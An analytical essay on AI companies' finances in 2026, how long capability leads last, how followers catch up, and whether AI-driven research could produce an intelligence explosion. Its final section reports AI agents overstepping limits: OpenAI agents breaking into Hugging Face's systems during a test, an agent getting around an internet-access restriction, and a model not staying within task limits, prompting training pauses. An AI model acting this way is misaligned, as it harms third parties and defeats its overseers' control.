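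Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to two items (filing quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The other was $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand had outgrown what it had booked.

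This delay slows the loop, because income earned today mostly buys computing power that arrives more than a year later, unless the developer pays extra. The delay also makes the earlier gains look better than they were. Revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, partly because customers competed for a supply that Anthropic had fixed before demand rose sharply.

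OpenAI's customers pay for much less. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, and OpenAI's come from press reports, except for its funds in hand, which OpenAI stated.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of operating costs | $0.97 | $0.48 |
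| Funds in hand at end of quarter | $132 billion | More than $130 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | About $750 billion |

According to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's revenue covered only about 38% of its costs in 2025. The company lost $20.9 billion from operations that year, and nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Revenue now covers a larger share of its costs, but its losses in dollars have continued to grow.

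### Why investors' money doesn't close the loop

A developer that earns $10 billion a quarter and spends $21 billion can grow only because investors supply the other $11 billion. They do so because they expect profits later, and they can change their minds. OpenAI reduced the target for its latest funding round from about $30 billion to about $20 billion. Its funds would last about three years at its third-quarter rate of loss, but its computing commitments run to the end of the decade. Those commitments would average close to $190 billion a year over four years.

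Anthropic is closer to financing itself, but its commitments are also growing faster than its income. About $71 billion of them fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its other costs in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, ran at an annual rate of roughly $23 billion. If those costs stayed the same, Anthropic would need about $94 billion in annual revenue to break even, 16% more than its October run rate. It could reach that within months if revenue kept growing at its 2026 pace, but it would have to use investors' money if growth stopped.

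Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Mint reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that sold the shares, don't expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays its running costs and buys equipment.

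Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. The reserve also helps Anthropic make deals with suppliers, who would probably not accept a company's promise to pay hundreds of billions of dollars if it had no cash.

Some of the AI companies' investors are also their suppliers. When Anthropic went public in November, it raised $81.3 billion in the offering, a small part of which went to its founders. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to buyers including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker records $10 billion of sales even though no customer has bought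 any AI labour.

Even the large cloud companies are looking for outside money. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, while investors increasingly doubt that data centres will pay off quickly. If those doubts spread, developers that depend on outside funding would be the first that had to slow down.

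### How outside money can still protect a leader

Investors' money can help a leader stay ahead even if it doesn't come from the loop. The $107.3 billion raised in November is more than Anthropic would earn in a year and a half at its third-quarter pace. A company with that much money can reserve scarce chips years in advance, leaving its rivals to wait or pay the higher short-term price.

The leading developer can rent its rivals' computers. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI unit, which develops the competing Grok models, up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips. A weaker developer may earn more by renting out its chips than by running its own AI on them. The deal gives the leader only temporary control of the chips, because from early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

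In the third quarter, however, Anthropic led in revenue but was the one paying the short-term price for computing power. It had grown faster than it had planned for, which raised its costs. Long contracts can also become a burden. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a combined $230 billion or more, whether or not it uses the capacity. If better chips halve the price of computing power, a follower that ordered later will pay less for the same work.

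In Sytsma's simulation, companies with more income get more hardware, but these accounts don't clearly show the same pattern. Anthropic's revenue is about 1.7 times OpenAI's, but its spending commitments are only about 1.2 times as large, and some of them run until 2036. OpenAI may therefore be planning to spend more per year than Anthropic despite earning less. It can do so only as long as investors cover the gap between its spending and its revenue.

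The two companies have similar reserves, so neither can easily outlast the other. A new developer would find it much harder to compete with both. Investors' money may therefore do more to protect a small group of developers from new competitors than to give one of them a permanent lead.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, largely because companies bought its programming tools. OpenAI lost its revenue lead even though it had more users and a better-known product.

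The ratio then stayed almost the same for a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a difficult summer because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

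OpenAI's recovery soon stalled. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. They attributed the shortfall mainly to customers' disappointment with its new model, GPT-6.2. By contrast, Anthropic had added $10 billion to its annualised revenue in October alone.

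One reversal is too little evidence to show how often leaders lose their place, but it is some evidence against the idea that revenue alone already makes a lead keep growing. Anthropic's success seems to have depended more on how its latest models compared with OpenAI's than on the companies' relative size. Anthropic also had backers, including Amazon and Google, rich enough to make up for its smaller income. A leader in AGI might face a challenger with equally rich backers.

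Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, so they are free to switch providers again. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them could cost Anthropic more than it earned in the third quarter of 2025.

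Competition also gives customers some of the gains from better technology. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. In September Anthropic said that its model Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% while preserving the company's margins. But a margin is a percentage of the price, so the same margin on a lower price yields less money per task. If a task sold for $1 and cost 15 cents to serve, Anthropic kept 85 cents. If the price falls to 60 cents at the same margin, it keeps 51 cents and must sell two-thirds more tasks to earn as much as before.

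### What slows the loop

Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that customers want more than its computers can deliver. More money eases that constraint only if suppliers have more equipment and power to sell. A data centre needs processors, memory chips and electricity together, and the scarcest of them limits how much AI it can run. If it has enough processors for 100,000 AI workers, enough memory for 80,000 and enough power for 60,000, it can run only 60,000, and buying more processors won't raise that number.

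New memory-chip factories and power stations take years to build, so shortages of chips and power slow every developer. These shortages hurt a follower more if the leader has already booked the supply, but they hurt the leader more if customers who can't get enough of its AI switch to the follower's.

Demand could replace computing power as the limit on growth. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have slowed because its programming tools have already reached most of the customers who want them. If so, more computing power would add little revenue until the company found other work for its AI.

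Firms have adopted AI widely but not deeply. Anthropic says that more than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with it in a year. That is roughly the cost of one employee, and most of these companies employ many thousands. But firms that start often increase their spending quickly. Customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Consumers are slower to pay, and only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users do.

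No company has AGI, and the market for AGI would be far larger than the one OpenAI and Anthropic sell to now. Their combined revenue run rate is about $131 billion a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and if roughly half of that goes to workers, the two companies' sales equal about a quarter of one per cent of what the world spends on labour. Most of those sales are of tools that make employees more productive. Their accounts therefore can't show what employers would pay for AI that needs no employee, or how quickly they would adopt it.

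### Models kept from general sale

A developer could also slow its own loop by not selling its best AI. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities. OpenAI also produced a large set of mathematical results with a model it hadn't released.

The companies gave mostly safety reasons for these decisions. An AI that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who fix those flaws. None of the cases shows a developer withholding AI because it expected to earn more by using it alone, which is what the theory of in-house use predicts. In December, OpenAI was still planning special models for cybersecurity customers, which suggests it wanted to sell such abilities once it could control who used them.

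A safety restriction can still have the same effect as a commercial one, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. But the developer gives up income by restricting access. OpenAI, which loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, can afford the lost income less easily than Anthropic.

Public shareholders may press a developer to sell its AI sooner. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI was safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's structure gives him some protection, since its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint most of the board.

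Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing power between training, research and its own use of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how much work its unreleased models do. It says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't. If he is right, Anthropic's own use of its AI may be worth more to it than sales to any customer.

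## How long leads in AI last, and whether AI research by AI is lengthening them

In a pitch to investors in early 2023, Anthropic wrote that its planned models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the pitch, and AIwire (2023) quotes it.

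Those later cycles have barely begun, but no company has yet pulled away from its rivals. On 28 October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year (PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). It scored 59, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, going by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

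However, Anthropic wrote of "companies", so its prediction allows for a small group that stays ahead of everyone else while its members keep overtaking one another. That version has held up better. Meta was still nine points behind Google in October, despite having one of the industry's largest budgets. The main test will be whether Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer reaches the top in 2027 or later.

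### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that GPT-4 held the record on this index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the record in turn. The median time they held it was about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

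These figures make leads look shorter than they are, because a company often beats its own record, as when OpenAI's o1 took the record from o1-mini. The table tracks leads by company instead of by model, using release dates from a later Epoch AI list.

| Company with the record | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 40 |
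| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |

Counted this way, the lead changed hands nine times, most recently when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI held the lead for 86% of the period, and its three most recent leads each lasted about six or seven months. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during the last of these, while OpenAI still had the best model.

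Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new record, and Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, although each score is uncertain by several points. A stricter count would produce fewer and longer leads.

An economist's newsletter post, *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over its competitors has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The conclusion may be right, but percentage leads on the ECI can't support it, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. If the competitors score 150, a 6% lead is nine points. Adding 100 to every score would keep the lead at nine points but reduce the percentage to less than 4%.

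### How far behind the followers are

Gaps in time are easier to interpret. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. On average, that model had set its record four months earlier. The delay rises to six months if the open model has to score higher, not just come within the margin of error. The average gap in score was eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a delay of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

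Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this estimate partly covers the same developers over a longer period.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used specific cyber tasks and simulated computer networks to measure how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability (The Decoder, *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It may have grown again by October 2026, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model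 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, but the two organisations may have used different tests.

All these estimates probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. In November, for instance, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026).

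Early reports can also overstate how close a rival model is. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said it matched models like Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks on their own). On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152 and Opus 4.8 scores 158, and the margins of error do not overlap.

### Why the same delay can mean a larger gap

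The record score on the index rose by about six points a year before OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. A developer six months behind the leader therefore used to trail by about three points and now trails by seven. If progress became ten times faster, the same six-month lag would put it 70 points behind, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

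One way to measure a follower's delay is to count the time between its model's release and that of the newest record-holder the model beats. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was about four months behind in January 2025, and it scored three points below the record. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about five months behind and five points below. The delay grew by only a month, but the gap in points grew by two-thirds because the record was rising quickly. Two releases can't establish a trend, but the averages for open models also show no sign that followers' delays have shortened as progress has sped up.

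The leader's profits depend mainly on which kinds of work it alone can sell. Suppose AI learns to do two new kinds of work each month, and the follower is six months behind. The leader is then the only seller of 12 kinds of work at any time. If AI learns 20 new kinds a month, the leader is the only seller of 120. But each monopoly still ends after six months, so the leader has to keep finding new work to replace what the follower can now do.

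### How followers catch up

A follower can start from what the leader has published, such as Google's transformer paper or OpenAI's announcement of o1. But companies now publish less. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full reasoning would have been good training data for rivals' models.

Rivals can still train their own models on the leading model's answers, a method called distillation. This lets a follower skip much of the costly trial and error behind a good model, because the answers already contain the result. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, since a model trained only to imitate another has no example of anything better. The follower must do its own research to get ahead.

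People carry knowledge between companies too. In the summer of 2025 Meta, disappointed with its Llama 4 models, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Llama 4 Maverick had been nine and a half months behind the record when it came out in April 2025. Muse Spark, which the new laboratory released a year later, was still six months behind. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff were not the only cause of the improvement.

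Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves stay hidden. In 2024 American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked for Chinese firms. Such files could help a rival build better infrastructure, whereas a rival could use a stolen model immediately. Trade data suggest that smugglers also moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in one month of the third quarter of 2026.

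Finally, a follower needs less computing power than the leader did to reach the same level, because training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, to train its V3 model 21 months later, and V3 scores seven points higher than GPT-4. Better methods don't give followers an advantage at the frontier, because the leader can use the same methods on more chips.

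### What DeepSeek-R1 closed and what it left open

DeepSeek-R1 combined several of these channels. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. By the end of December, DeepSeek had a capable ordinary model, V3. To turn it into a reasoning model, DeepSeek gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and training reinforced the attempts that produced better answers than its average.

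In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that this training alone raised an early version's score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. It then added training to make the model's answers readable. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1 preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores 139.7, against 133.1 for V3, 135.8 for the preview and 142.7 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month before R1.

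DeepSeek then helped others follow by publishing R1 and its training method. It also used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with R1, to teach six smaller models to reason. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had itself trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but did not publish enough for outsiders to judge how much this had helped DeepSeek.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. The figure left out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so a newcomer could not have repeated DeepSeek's work for the same amount. It still helped convince many people that AI had become cheap to copy.

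R1 didn't fully close the gap in ability either. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's list to score higher than o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025, seven months after o1. By then OpenAI had released o3-pro, which scored almost five points higher than o1. DeepSeek later fell further behind. Its V4 Pro, as updated in August 2026, beat a record set eight months earlier, a delay twice as long as R1's.

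Sytsma points out that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can leave the gaps in deployment and hardware open. OpenAI's sales support this. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in 2025, when anyone with enough chips could run DeepSeek's R1 without paying for the model. If copying a model had been enough to take OpenAI's customers, its revenue should have suffered.

Computing power is not decisive by itself, though. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, and called its own expansion "materially ahead and widening". Anthropic still took the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 and earned more revenue than OpenAI. OpenAI was also making a sales pitch, and the figure for Anthropic was its own guess.

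### When AI research would feed on itself

So far, followers have stayed within months of the leader. They might fall further behind if AI began to do most of the research that improves AI. Eth and Davidson, whose work Sytsma used to set his self-improvement parameter, ask whether AI that could do all of this research would set off a software intelligence explosion.

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

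Suppose r is 2. When total research doubles, software doubles twice, so the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work but takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the chips become only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. An explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency would take if the first took a year.

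| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Eth and Davidson think past improvements in algorithms suggest that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome the growing difficulty of that research. They discuss two obstacles. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and experiments need chips, which AI researchers can't replace by thinking harder. Developers might get around these by improving existing models instead of starting again, and by learning more from small experiments. But the need for chips looks like a serious obstacle for today's companies. Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for training, research and its own work with Claude, so extra AI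 researchers would compete with experiments for chips.

An explosion could increase the leader's advantage even if the follower went through the same process six months later. When the follower starts, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If r is 2, this ratio grows to 3.3 by the time the leader completes its fifth doubling, nearly three years after it started. If r is 1, the ratio stays at 1.4, and if r is 0.5, it shrinks towards 1. The follower could do better by copying the leader. Kokotajlo's claim that leaks would not speed up along with research matters most in an explosion, because each month of delay would set the follower back more than the last.

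### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are consistent. If AI does 26% of the work without any human effort, and people do the other 74% as fast as before, research takes 74% as long, so its pace rises by 35%. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace this way. Even 35% may be too high, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads and experiments still have to wait for chips.

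A newer estimate is higher. Linford, citing the Associated Press, reported in November that METR had concluded Anthropic's pace of development had doubled. The pace may have risen since the summer, or METR may have measured something different. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the published version left out most of the evidence. A doubling could also have causes other than AI doing research, such as more chips and staff.

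OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If a researcher has to step in that often, the system saves less time than its success rate suggests.

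Other researchers have found little sign that AI's contribution to AI research is causing runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough for that. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models kept improving on other tests. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

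Epoch AI's index doesn't show a new acceleration either. A straight line through the record scores set between September 2024 and June 2026 predicts a score of about 167 for late October, when the four best models scored 166 or slightly more. The index did speed up in 2024, but that was because people had found a better way to train models, and DeepSeek adopted it within months. If AI systems doing research doubled Anthropic's pace this autumn, the effect might not appear in released models until 2027.

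The tests may also stop being informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The companies can see more than outsiders, but they are judging themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much research Claude led, and it published the result weeks before it offered shares to the public. OpenAI was seeking new investors when it announced its research intern. Both had a reason to make their AI look useful, though a company that fears regulation may have a reason to play down what its AI can do.

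Even a doubling in the pace of AI research would not lengthen the lead if every developer sped up equally. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI in their research, and a smaller developer can rent their released models to write its own code. The leader pulls further ahead only to the extent that its unreleased AI is better than what the others can rent or build, or that it can afford to run much more AI than they can.

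### When leaders stop for safety

In 2026 leading developers also slowed themselves down. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

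At the current pace of progress, a two-week pause sets a developer back about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and a three-month pause sets it back three and a half points. Google moved ahead of OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index in October, while GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but Google had already been catching up. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also not unusually late. It came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 earlier in the year.

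A company that delays releasing a finished model loses sales and its place in the public rankings, but it can still use the model for research if it considers that safe. Stopping training also lets rivals catch up in ability.

If the leading developer pauses for as long as its lead, its follower catches up, however fast AI is improving. But the lead is worth more when AI is improving faster. A developer with a three-month lead that pauses for three months today gives up a few benchmark points and perhaps some customers. If software efficiency were doubling every month, it would give up an eightfold advantage in efficiency. A developer would then have the most to lose from pausing when its systems were changing too fast for anyone to test them properly, unless it could trust its rivals to pause too.
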